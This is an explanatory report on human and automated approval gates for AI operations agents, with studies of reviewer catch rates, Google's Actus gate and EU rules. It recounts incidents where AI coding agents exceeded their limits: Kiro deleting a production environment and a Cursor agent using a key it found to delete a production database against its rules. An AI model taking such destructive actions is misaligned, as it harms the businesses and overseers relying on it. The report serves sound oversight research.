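During an outage, engineers will look for a way around the approval step, and they need a legitimate one. The usual solution is a "break-glass" account, which gives a named engineer broad access for about an hour, alerts her colleagues as soon as she uses it, and leads to a review afterwards. The agent must not have access to this account. In an emergency, it should be able to take only the containment actions that the company approved in advance.

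The outage may also disable the approval step. If reviewers sign in through a company directory that has failed, nobody can approve anything. The agent should then be unable to change anything that needs approval, while people continue working through emergency ("break-glass") accounts that don't depend on the directory. Frequent use of those accounts when there is no outage suggests that the normal approval process is too slow.

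A change that spans the data centre and the cloud is also difficult because one half can succeed while the other fails. Suppose the agent proposes to replace the password that the retailer's cloud payment service uses to log in to the order database. If the database stops accepting the old password before the payment service has the new one, payments stop. The reviewers should see the whole change as one proposal, because neither half makes sense alone. The cloud team and the database team may both have to approve it, and the gate should release nothing until they have.

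The safest plan keeps both ends working throughout. An executor in the data centre adds a second login with the new password, and an executor in the cloud switches the payment service to it. Once nothing has used the old login for a day, the data centre executor removes it. The company can easily reverse the change until then, so it might be worth requiring separate approval for the removal.

Each executor holds credentials only for its own side. The data centre executor can collect approved work by connecting out to the gate, so the data centre does not have to accept connections from the internet. If the connection drops after the first step, the retailer is left with an unused login, which does little harm. Someone still has to receive an alert when a change stays half-finished past its deadline, since each team may think its own part is complete.

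### Google's Actuation Agent

Google has built a gate of this kind, called the Actuation Agent (Actus), for its own infrastructure. AI Operator, the agent that investigates incidents, cannot run scripts directly and has to send every change through Actus. Although Actus is called an agent, Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe its safety limits as deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same answer.

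To drain a cell, for example, AI Operator first receives a list of tools that Actus has filtered to suit the situation. It then submits an EvaluateAction request. Actus fills in the parameters and turns the request into a concrete plan, so that later checks apply to specific steps rather than to the model's description of the action.

Actus then runs pre-flight checks on the plan. It performs a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident, and looks for other actions in progress. The last check is needed because two agents could each drain a different cell, and although either drain would be safe alone, the two together could leave too few machines for the traffic. Google's control layer also verifies that the remaining machines have enough capacity, and it limits how many such actions can happen across the company. It applies the same rules to agents and people.

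Actus also makes the downgrade from L3 to L2 when an action's risk score is too high or production looks abnormal. It then holds the action until an engineer decides, and the agent can't overrule this. After the action, Actus keeps querying the infrastructure to see whether the change worked. The "Red Button" is part of Actus too, so engineers can stop changes even if the agent is malfunctioning.

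These checks mostly establish that an action is safe to attempt, and are weaker at establishing whether it is the right one. The retailer's restart related to an open incident and conflicted with no other change, so it would have passed both of those checks despite the missing link to the warehouse. Another weakness is that an attacker who took control of Actus could change almost anything that agents can. The paper by Papapanagiotou and colleagues is good evidence of how to build such a gate, but not of how well one works, because it doesn't report how often Actus blocks or downgrades a request, or how many bad actions get past it.

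### Two failures in production

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in one region. GeekWire reports that four unnamed people told the Financial Times the interruption lasted 13 hours and came after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon published a rebuttal blaming user error. It said the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), which could have led to the same problem with any tool or with manual work. It called the event extremely limited and said no customers had inquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. According to Gizmodo, two people normally had to approve Kiro's changes, but this time it had the engineer's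 permissions and needed no approval.

The two sides disagree more about blame than about what happened. On either account, the agent lacked a separate identity and an approval requirement based on the action rather than the user's rank. Amazon is right that someone with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. A person would probably have hesitated, though, and requiring approval to delete production environments would have stopped both the person and the agent. It is still unclear what the engineer knew. The opinion column *What really caused that AWS outage in December?* (2026) reports that AWS would not clarify what Kiro had asked or how the engineer had replied.

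Amazon has since required peer review for production access. The Stack points out that the company didn't define "peer" or say whether the rule covers an agent's access. Reviewing who gets access is also different from reviewing each change.

The public record doesn't show how common such incidents are at Amazon. Fortune (2026) reported in March that internal documents had cited AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference disappeared before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI wasn't the cause.

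The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates a more damaging failure to 24 April 2026. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, kept its database with the cloud provider Railway. Its founder, Crane, describes the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it had a problem with a credential. It found a Railway access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, apparently to fix the problem. The volume held the production database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and Crane spent the next day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails.

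Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It agrees with Crane's about the key and the command but differs on the backups and permissions. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable and that Railway later recovered all the data, which Crane didn't yet know when he wrote. Crane also says every Railway key has full power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed but concedes that the process for creating a key didn't make the right choice obvious.

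There was no approval gate between the agent and the deletion, and other controls were missing too. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses, and a key limited to that purpose could not have deleted data. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but its API, the interface through which programs send commands, deleted at once. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. The delay wouldn't have prevented the deletion, but it would have let Crane reverse it.

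Written rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands. Crane quotes what he calls its confession, in which it lists the rules it broke. A language model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the episode shows that those rules could not be relied on to stop it.

Abdelwahab now recommends that agents connect through a newer Railway interface with a fixed set of tools, and claims that this makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue". The fixed set restricts only agents that use that interface. The PocketOS agent called the API directly, and another agent could do the same with any key it finds.

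### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Article 9 requires them to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change to their IT systems in a controlled way. The details are in technical standards, Delegated Regulation 2024/1774. Article 17 of the standards requires firms to keep the functions that approve changes independent of those that request and implement them. Firms also need fall-back procedures for failed changes, and must document, re-evaluate and approve emergency changes after making them. Under Article 21, firms must limit shared accounts as far as possible and be able to identify who did what. Some smaller firms follow simpler rules.

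These provisions don't specifically address AI agents or require a person to approve each change. But an agent that requests, approves and carries out the same restart would be hard to reconcile with Article 17, and one that uses an engineer's login would be hard to reconcile with Article 21. A bank would have a better case for letting an agent make small changes alone if an independent team approved the limits in advance and a separate executor enforced them, though supervisors may take a stricter view.

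The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires that people can oversee such a system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, overriding or reversing its output, and stopping it. It doesn't generally require approval of each action. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new date for stand-alone systems in the fields listed in the Act's Annex III as 2 December 2027. Those fields include the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, such as large cloud services and data centres. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

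Many operations agents will probably remain outside Article 14 even after that date. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that an infrastructure system is high-risk only if it meets several conditions, including that it is intended for use as a "safety component". The law firm bases this on the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a system qualifies as a safety component under the draft if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

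An agent that restarts a retailer's payment service is unlikely to meet these conditions. An agent that controls the cooling in a cloud provider's data centre might meet them, even if its purpose is to save electricity, because a mistake could overheat the equipment and start a fire.

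## Finding out whether reviewers catch bad changes

At 11:04 the retailer's approval gate worked as designed, but the restart it allowed cut off the warehouse. A gate can run for a year without anyone bypassing it and still stop almost nothing. Its records show that a person approved each change, but not whether that person would have noticed a bad one.

### A test with 1,053 people

A large test of this comes from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one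 permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Auto mode replaces the user's approval with a classifier, here a language model that judges whether an action is safe. It blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

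Anthropic doesn't say which commands it used or what kinds of harm they would have done. This affects the comparison because the classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If the test commands came from those categories, 89% is probably close to the classifier's best performance. The article also doesn't say how many safe commands the testers or the classifier would have blocked in the same test. Catch rates are hard to interpret without that figure, because a reviewer could catch every harmful command by rejecting everything.

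The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than it looks, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The figures therefore compare different people at different points, not the same people as they tire. Testers who had already answered 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start, though fatigue still seems the more likely explanation.

It is hard to say how an operations engineer would compare with the testers. The testers would have lost nothing if the command ran, whereas the retailer's engineer would spend her afternoon repairing the database. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to justify a new default in a product it sells. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe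 behaviour, but he notes that the classifier still missed 11% and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

Data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026. A high approval rate isn't evidence of carelessness if nearly all the commands are safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which is more informative because it suggests that they read plans but skim commands. However, people also reject plans because they would prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch bad plans.

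Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, though, so some of the gap may come from differences in the work. A language model did the grading, which may also have affected the results.

### Why attentive people miss bad changes

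Psychologists have studied this decline in attention since the 1940s. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) asked people to watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and respond whenever it made a double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour.

People are more likely to miss something they are looking for when it is rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task reported in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer whose agent is right 98% of the time is much closer to the second situation. As the agent improves, she has fewer bad proposals to catch but may well miss a larger share of them.

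A reviewer also sees the agent's recommendation, which exposes her to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review, distinguishes errors of omission, where a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't point it out, from errors of commission, where she follows wrong advice. The engineer's failure to ask about the warehouse was an error of omission. The review concludes that both experts and novices make these errors and that training and instructions don't prevent them, so telling the engineer to be more careful is unlikely to help much. It also finds that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention, as they normally do for an engineer during an incident.

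Sometimes even an alert reviewer can't catch a bad change, because the request doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative (a few reports fell into both groups). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code that file contains.

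Reviewers' own accounts are a poor substitute for measurement, because even honest reviewers don't know about the faults they failed to notice. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

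### The record of change approval boards

People doubted the value of approval before AI agents began proposing changes. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), now a Google research programme, surveyed organisations for several years about how they release software. Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018) report in *Accelerate* that organisations requiring approval from outside the team, by a manager or a change advisory board, released less often and took longer to deliver changes and to restore service after a failure, yet their changes failed no less often. The book recommends review by colleagues within the team, with automated checks to detect bad changes.

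These survey correlations can't show that boards slow organisations down or fail to protect them. A company might have set up a board because its changes kept failing, and the board could be preventing many failures even if the company's failure rate looks average. Banks and insurers are more likely to have both boards and old systems that are slow to change. Still, if external approval greatly reduced failures, we would expect some sign of it in the failure rates, so a company that relies on a board should have its own evidence that the board works. A board meets days after the work and knows the system less well than the team does, so we can learn little from these findings about a database engineer reviewing a change to her own database.

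### Twenty bad proposals in a thousand

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals and 20 of them are bad. Reviewers who catch 13.6% of the bad ones stop about three and let about 17 through. A check that catches 89% lets about two through. If everyone reviewed as the testers did after 50 requests, 19 would get through. Under the earlier cost rule, a 13.6% catch rate raises the break-even loss for a $55 review from $5,500 to about $20,000.

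This is almost impossible to see from the approval rate. Reviewers who approve 97% of the 1,000 proposals reject 30. At a catch rate of 13.6%, three of those are bad and the other 27 are good changes that somebody has to rework. A team that caught all 20 bad proposals and wrongly rejected ten good ones would have the same approval rate, so a manager looking at a dashboard couldn't tell the two teams apart.

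An automatic check also raises false alarms. On 10,000 actions by its own employees, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would block about four of the 980 good proposals here. A quick first stage blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, which would be about 83 of those proposals, and a slower second stage clears most of them. The second stage also clears some actions it should block. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to.

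The 89% rate may therefore not hold for other kinds of mistake. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that auto mode missed far more than Anthropic had reported, partly because it didn't check file edits. Many bad operations proposals are probably ambiguous in the same way, since the command is legitimate but the target or timing is wrong.

### Measuring a team's own catch rate

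The retailer can use seeded faults to measure how often its own engineers would stop a bad restart, which none of these figures show. Seeded faults are deliberately bad proposals placed among real ones in a safe setting. Airports do something similar by having X-ray machines add pictures of weapons to images of passengers' bags.

Faults planted to test reviewers have to be believable, and past incidents are the best source. An engineer can take a real proposal and change one detail, so that a restart names the live database instead of the test copy, or a rollback depends on a backup that no longer exists. She should also keep a harmless version of each proposal, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects anything unfamiliar will look excellent. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic approvers this way, pairing 102 dangerous tasks with 102 "safe twins" that had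 the same request and command but ran harmless code.

A seeded proposal must never run, even if the reviewer approves it. The gate can keep a list of the seeded proposals' fingerprints, and the executor can block any proposal on the list, while the reviewer's screen looks the same as usual. Faults that imitate a live outage belong in a rehearsal, because during a real outage they would take attention from customers' problems. Reviewers try harder in a rehearsal, so the company should treat the share of faults they catch there as an upper limit on what they would catch in normal work.

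Seeded faults should also be rare. If half the proposals in a test are bad, reviewers look for faults more carefully than usual. One in 50 is more realistic, but measurement is then slow, because 1,000 proposals include only 20 seeded faults. If reviewers catch ten of the 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 30% to 70%. If they catch 50 of 100, the range narrows to between 40% and 60%. Most teams will have to combine results from several reviewers over several months. Even a small test can expose a serious problem, though, because a team that catches three of 20 almost certainly has a catch rate below 40%.

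When the company scores the test, it should count a rejection or an edit that removes the fault as a catch, but not an expired proposal. It should also read the reviewers' reasons, since a reviewer might reject a restart because of the time of day without noticing that it targets the wrong database. Results should be separated by kind of fault. An average of 50% might mean that reviewers catch every wrong target and no missing dependencies. Recording how many requests a reviewer had already answered that day would show whether her catch rate falls as the testers' did.

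Testers should seed some faults before the dry run and other automatic checks to test the whole gate, and others after those checks to test the reviewer on what would normally reach her.

Reviewers should know that the company runs these tests, but not when. They should see the fault immediately after deciding, while they still remember what they looked at. If the results affect their pay, they will protect themselves by rejecting good changes. The company must keep seeded proposals out of any records the agent learns from, because the agent didn't write them.

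The method can test only for faults that somebody has thought of. Before the phone call at 11:20, nobody at the retailer would have written a test involving the warehouse. Now the retailer can show the 11:01 proposal to other database engineers and give half of them a list of the programs connected to the database. If those with the list catch the problem and the others don't, the retailer should add the list to the screen. If both groups miss it, adding more information to the screen won't help. A measured catch rate also lets the retailer estimate how many real faults its reviewers have missed.

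### Which remedies improve the catch rate

Sending reviewers fewer requests to reduce fatigue doesn't guarantee that they read the rest more carefully. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. In a second group, a model approved some actions and left people ten requests to review, and they blocked 53.9%. A third group wrote standing rules first, which cut the average to 10.9 requests, and about 40% of the seven were stopped.

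The third group's rules did little because people set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel protected. The study is a weak test of fatigue, since a session of about 11 minutes and 18 requests is too short to exhaust anyone. Cutting 200 requests a day to ten might still help a lot. A company that does this should judge the result by measuring the catch rate before and after, not by the drop in requests.

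The 39% rejection rate gives some support for reviewing plans, but it shows only that people engage with them. A plan also lets the reviewer judge the purpose of a change as well as the command. None of these studies tested whether people catch the same fault more often in a plan than in a series of separate requests. A plan describes what the agent intends, so it may not reveal harm that comes from something the agent doesn't know.

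Giving reviewers better evidence has firmer support. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied cases where each step looks harmless on its own. In one, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

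Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them bad, using one of four screens. Those with an ordinary approval request caught 45% of the bad ones. Adding the exact details of the action raised this to 57%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log raised it to 68%. The fourth screen had the same facts as the log but stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed one, and people using it caught 76%. They also approved fewer good requests (86%, against 92% with the ordinary screen) and took a median of 33 seconds instead of 16.

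Most of the gain came from giving people the facts. Arranging them added a further gain, but with 20 people per screen, that could be due to chance. For faults that depended on a chain of earlier steps, the arranged screen did no better than the log. An operations team should start by putting the missing facts on the screen, such as the list of connected programs, before spending months on layout.

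The order in which reviewers see information may also matter. The arranged screen described the effect of the action without giving a verdict, so the reviewer had to reach her own. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that make people think before they accept an AI system's advice, including one that asks for their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least. For a database restart, the gate could show the evidence and ask the engineer for her own diagnosis before revealing the agent's. This extra step would be reasonable if she had to do it twice a week, but intolerable if she had to do it forty times a day.

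Adding a second reviewer helps less than it would if the two reviewers made their mistakes independently. Two independent reviewers who each catch 13.6% of bad proposals would together catch 25%, so 15 of the 20 bad proposals would still get through. If each caught half, they would together catch 75%. But reviewers who look at the same screen won't be independent, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. Each reviewer may also assume that the other has read the proposal properly. A second reviewer is more useful if the two see different evidence, as when the cloud team reviews one half of a change and the database team reviews the other.

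Anthropic's figures show that such errors can overlap strongly, even between a person and a machine. The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands. People would have stopped about 16 of those at their usual catch rate, but they stopped only six. Adding a person after the classifier would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

This is a reason to be careful with the last remedy, in which people review whatever automatic screening leaves. If the screen removes 18 of the 20 bad proposals, a person who reviews everything left has to find two among nearly a thousand, and those two are likely to be hard to spot. It makes more sense to give the reviewer only the high-impact changes and those the screen can't classify.

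A screen can also work much better when it examines a command's effects as well as its text. Wu and colleagues ran each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, recorded its effects, and gave a short report to a language model that decided whether to allow the command. With only the conversation and the command, this model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, so its decisions were mostly guesses. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of them, and it blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 62.7% under Claude Code's auto mode, which judges a command's text without seeing its effects. That comparison used a classifier model from OpenAI instead of Anthropic's, so it tests auto mode's method more than Anthropic's product.

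This is in effect a dry run for commands that lack one, with similar limits. The isolated copy has no network access, so it can show that a command tried to contact another system but not what would have happened there. If the retailer rehearsed its restart on a copy of the database, the rehearsal wouldn't show how the restart would affect the warehouse, because the dispatch system wouldn't be connected to the copy.

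Missing data also makes screening harder in hybrid estates. Hossain and colleagues tested a second monitor, which tracks where data came from and reports "unknown" when its evidence is incomplete. It caught 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps when it had full records, but 64% when it had partial ones. With partial records, blocking every unknown case also cut the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed to 77%. They suggest sending unknown cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. The retailer's data centre records no traces, so most cases there could have to go to a person.

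### Whether human review can scale

Jason Bloomberg, who advises companies on technology, argues in SiliconANGLE's *Why ‘human in the loop’ falls short* (2026) that any scheme that depends on human approval will fail as agents multiply. He reasons that people stop paying attention to automation that is rarely wrong, and that agents act in seconds while approvals take hours. The workload supports his argument, since reviewing 1,000 proposals a week at ten minutes each would take 167 hours, the full-time work of more than four engineers. Making them review faster would save money, but they would catch fewer bad changes.

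Bloomberg considers the usual remedies insufficient, including having people set rules and limits before agents start work. Yan's results give some support to his doubt about setting rules in advance, since participants who could decide in advance mostly chose to decide later. Bloomberg's alternative is for companies to treat automation as a tool within people's own work and never let agents make decisions that directly affect the business. This is less convincing, because for an operations agent it would bring back most of the approvals that he expects to fail.

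One objection is that Anthropic tested a poor form of review. Its testers saw one command at a time, often after dozens of others, on a system that wasn't theirs. People did much better in the studies by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues, where there were few requests and the screens explained more. But bad actions were also far more common in those studies, which makes them easier to catch. The difference between 13.6% and 76% therefore doesn't measure the benefit of a better screen. None of the three studies tested operations engineers on their own systems. Despite its results, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

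The case against human review is therefore strong for routine commands but unproven for a few well-prepared decisions. If the retailer screens or approves in advance 950 of its 1,000 weekly proposals, reviewing the other 50 takes about eight hours, which leaves engineers time to read them properly. The retailer can then seed faults among those 50 to test whether the extra time helps engineers catch them. If they still miss most of the seeded faults despite good evidence and few interruptions, more approvals won't make the database safer. The company would do better to make the restart less harmful, for instance by having the dispatch system reconnect automatically, or to stop letting the agent propose it.

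## Reading approvals and rejections as evidence

The retailer will only ever have a few seeded faults, but it will soon have thousands of ordinary decisions and will want to use them to teach the agent which changes to propose. However, a reviewer's decision depends on what she knew, what her screen showed and how long she had, as well as on the quality of the proposal. A log that records only "approved" or "rejected" leaves out those circumstances.

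### One proposal, three rejections

Suppose the agent repeats its 11:01 proposal, in the same words, on three later days. Each time it reports that payments are slow and nearly all the database's connections are in use, and it asks to restart the database. A different engineer is on call each day, and each rejects the proposal.

The first engineer finds that the network link between the cloud and the data centre is losing traffic. Payment requests hold their database connections open while they wait for replies, so the bad link has used up all the connections. The agent's diagnosis is wrong, and a restart wouldn't help for long. The second engineer agrees with the diagnosis and the remedy, but a backup is running until noon and a restart would ruin it. She would approve the same restart at 12:05. The third has no technical objection, but the finance department is closing the quarter's accounts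 and has asked for no interruptions before Friday, in an email the agent can't read.

If the agent learns only that people rejected the restart three times, it will probably infer that a restart is the wrong remedy for full connections, though it was the right one on the second and third days. The next time the database is stuck at three in the morning, the agent may propose something worse, or nothing. It should have learned from the first rejection to check the network link before blaming the database, and from the second to look for a running backup and suggest a time. From the third it should have learned a temporary rule that it should drop on Friday, and nothing about databases.

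Reviewers reject proposals for other reasons too. The agent may have diagnosed the problem correctly but proposed a more drastic fix than necessary, for example when closing idle connections would be enough. Or the proposal may lack evidence. In that case the reviewer hasn't judged the change to be bad, and might approve it if the agent added a list of the programs connected to the database.

Business reasons are the hardest for an agent to learn from. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes an agent platform at the Chinese technology company Tencent that runs recommender systems, which choose the offers customers see. People there mostly approve retries of failed training jobs. The paper gives two reasons for keeping human decisions in the platform. Some of the agent's diagnoses made sense on their own terms but broke business rules that the agent couldn't see. Operators also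 made decisions for reasons that nobody had written into the agent's instructions, such as an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze. The paper gives no specific cases or counts, so it supports the idea that such reasons exist but doesn't show how common they are.

Some rejections are mistakes. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. These rates won't carry over to real work, because about a third of the game's commands are threats, which gives players good reason to be suspicious. Still, a learner that treats every rejection as correct would mistake a cautious reviewer's habits for facts about the system.

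### What an approval can mean

A reviewer may approve a proposal after checking that it is right, because it looks plausible, or without reading it. The time she took helps a little to distinguish these cases. If she approves a long proposal three seconds after opening it, she probably didn't read it, unless she has approved the same proposal to add a server thirty times and needs only a glance.

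Knowing who approved a suggestion also helps. Ao and colleagues had the impression that campaign managers treated the agent's suggestion as authoritative, while engineers treated it as a hypothesis to edit. They offer this only as an idea to test, since their pilot had 16 runs by test users. If this is true, an engineer's approval is better evidence than a manager's that the suggestion was right.

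A verified outcome is stronger evidence than an approval, but it doesn't confirm the agent's reasoning. The retailer's restart made payments fast again, but would have done so even if the agent had misunderstood why the connections were full. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem at Meta, where an agent investigates incidents and people make the repairs. After an incident, a language model compares the agent's saved investigation with the cause that responders later established. It scores separately whether the agent found the exact cause, whether it pointed in a useful direction, and whether its claims followed from the evidence it cited. The agent found the exact cause in 45% of scored cases and gave a useful direction in 60%. A single right-or-wrong score would hide that difference and give full credit for a lucky guess.

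Meta's scoring leaves out cases with no reliable account of the cause. The retailer should likewise leave out approved changes that nobody checked afterwards. If it counts each one as a success because nobody complained, the agent will learn most confidently from changes that people barely examined.

### What to record

The gate can save most of what a learner needs at the moment of decision. For the restart at 11:04, a useful record would look like this:

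| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System state | Payments take four seconds; nearly all database connections in use; no payment software release since Friday |
| Proposal | Restart the order database now; two minutes of downtime; no rollback |
| Evidence shown | Database status, March incident note, traces as far as the data centre; no dry run |
| Decision | Approved |
| Edits | None |
| Reason | Customers may be giving up; a restart worked in March |
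| Reviewer | Name, and role as database engineer on call |
| Time taken | Three minutes after the proposal, with the reading time shown separately |
| Verified outcome | Payments normal at 11:06; warehouse dispatch system disconnected, reported by phone at 11:20 |

The evidence field should hold what was on the screen when the engineer made the decision. Ghosh and colleagues warn that incident reports mix what responders knew during the incident with what they found out later. If the retailer adds the warehouse to the saved evidence after the phone call, the engineer will seem to have ignored a warning that she never saw. The record should also distinguish a query that found nothing from a query that failed, because missing traces from the data centre don't show that it was healthy.

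*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) gives a similar example of a decision record that also includes the policy version in force, any warning of prompt injection, and dissenting views. Dissent is easily left out, but if the cloud engineer argued against the restart and the database engineer approved it, a record of only the approval makes the case look easier than it was.

Reviewers won't write a long explanation for each decision, so the form can offer a short list of reasons (wrong diagnosis, wrong remedy, bad timing, missing evidence, business reason) with an optional note. Reviewers in a hurry will tend to pick whichever reason is easiest to click. A company can check for this by asking a few reviewers each week to explain a recent decision and comparing their answers with the reasons they selected.

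The log also needs to distinguish between kinds of event. An acceptance means that the change went to the executor as proposed. A modification usually gives the learner more information than a rejection, because it shows what the reviewer preferred. If she moves the restart from 11:05 to 20:00, she objects to the timing and little else. An override sets aside an earlier human or automated decision, as when the person running the incident releases a change that the reviewer rejected. Neither an emergency bypass through a break-glass account nor an expired proposal is a judgment on the agent's proposal.

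The design of the approval form can make these categories hard to tell apart. Tencent's approval cards let an operator approve, reject or supply custom settings, and Ao and colleagues plan to use the share of custom settings as a sign of how often operators disagree with the agent's suggestion. But when the agent's stated confidence falls below 0.4, the card disables the approve button and the operator has to enter custom settings. Unless the log marks those cards, they will look like disagreements even though the operator could not approve the suggestion.

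A system should record the result of a change in a separate field from the decision to approve or reject it. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) gives the example of an approved action that fails because of a firewall error, which a system must not record as a rejection. The agent also shouldn't conclude from the failure that the remedy doesn't work, because the remedy was never tried.

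### The change that never ran

When the second engineer rejects the restart, nobody finds out whether it would have fixed the payments. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Wei (2020) explains it in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* with the example of a bank, which sees whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Even after an approved restart, operations teams don't see what would have happened without it, and some slow services recover by themselves.

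The missing outcomes make it much harder to correct a wrong rejection than a wrong approval. Damage from a bad change may reveal the reviewer's error in approving it, but if she rejects a good change, the fault continues or somebody fixes it another way, and her decision still looks reasonable. An agent that learns from these records may become too cautious, and once it stops proposing a type of change, there will be no new evidence to correct it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes the point that an algorithm can't learn anything about a group of cases without further assumptions if it never sees their true outcomes. For example, if the retailer's engineers have always rejected changes to the old storage appliance, nobody can tell from their decisions whether the agent proposes good ones.

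The outcomes of approved changes may not show how rejected ones would have gone. Suppose 95% of approved restarts succeed. The rejected restarts might have done much worse, because engineers rejected them on days when they knew about a backup or a failing link. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) identifies this further difficulty, which arises when the person deciding has information missing from the algorithm's records. Better records reduce it, which is another argument for saving the reviewer's reasons.

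A company can recover some of the missing evidence in other ways, most directly by simulation. The retailer can restart a copy of the database under recorded traffic and see whether the connections fill up again. This tests the technical fix, but not the effect on the warehouse or the finance department.

Replay gives the agent the original alert and the saved answers to its queries, and shows what it would propose now. At Meta, Ghosh and colleagues run the old and new versions of the agent's instructions on the same saved evidence, and withhold the later incident report because it contains the answer. Replay can't recover evidence that nobody saved, so if the new version asks about the network link and the old one never did, there may be no saved answer. It also can't reproduce access permissions, overloaded systems or the timing of events across systems. Most importantly, it doesn't test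 the proposed change. A replay can show that the agent would no longer propose a restart, but not whether the restart would have worked.

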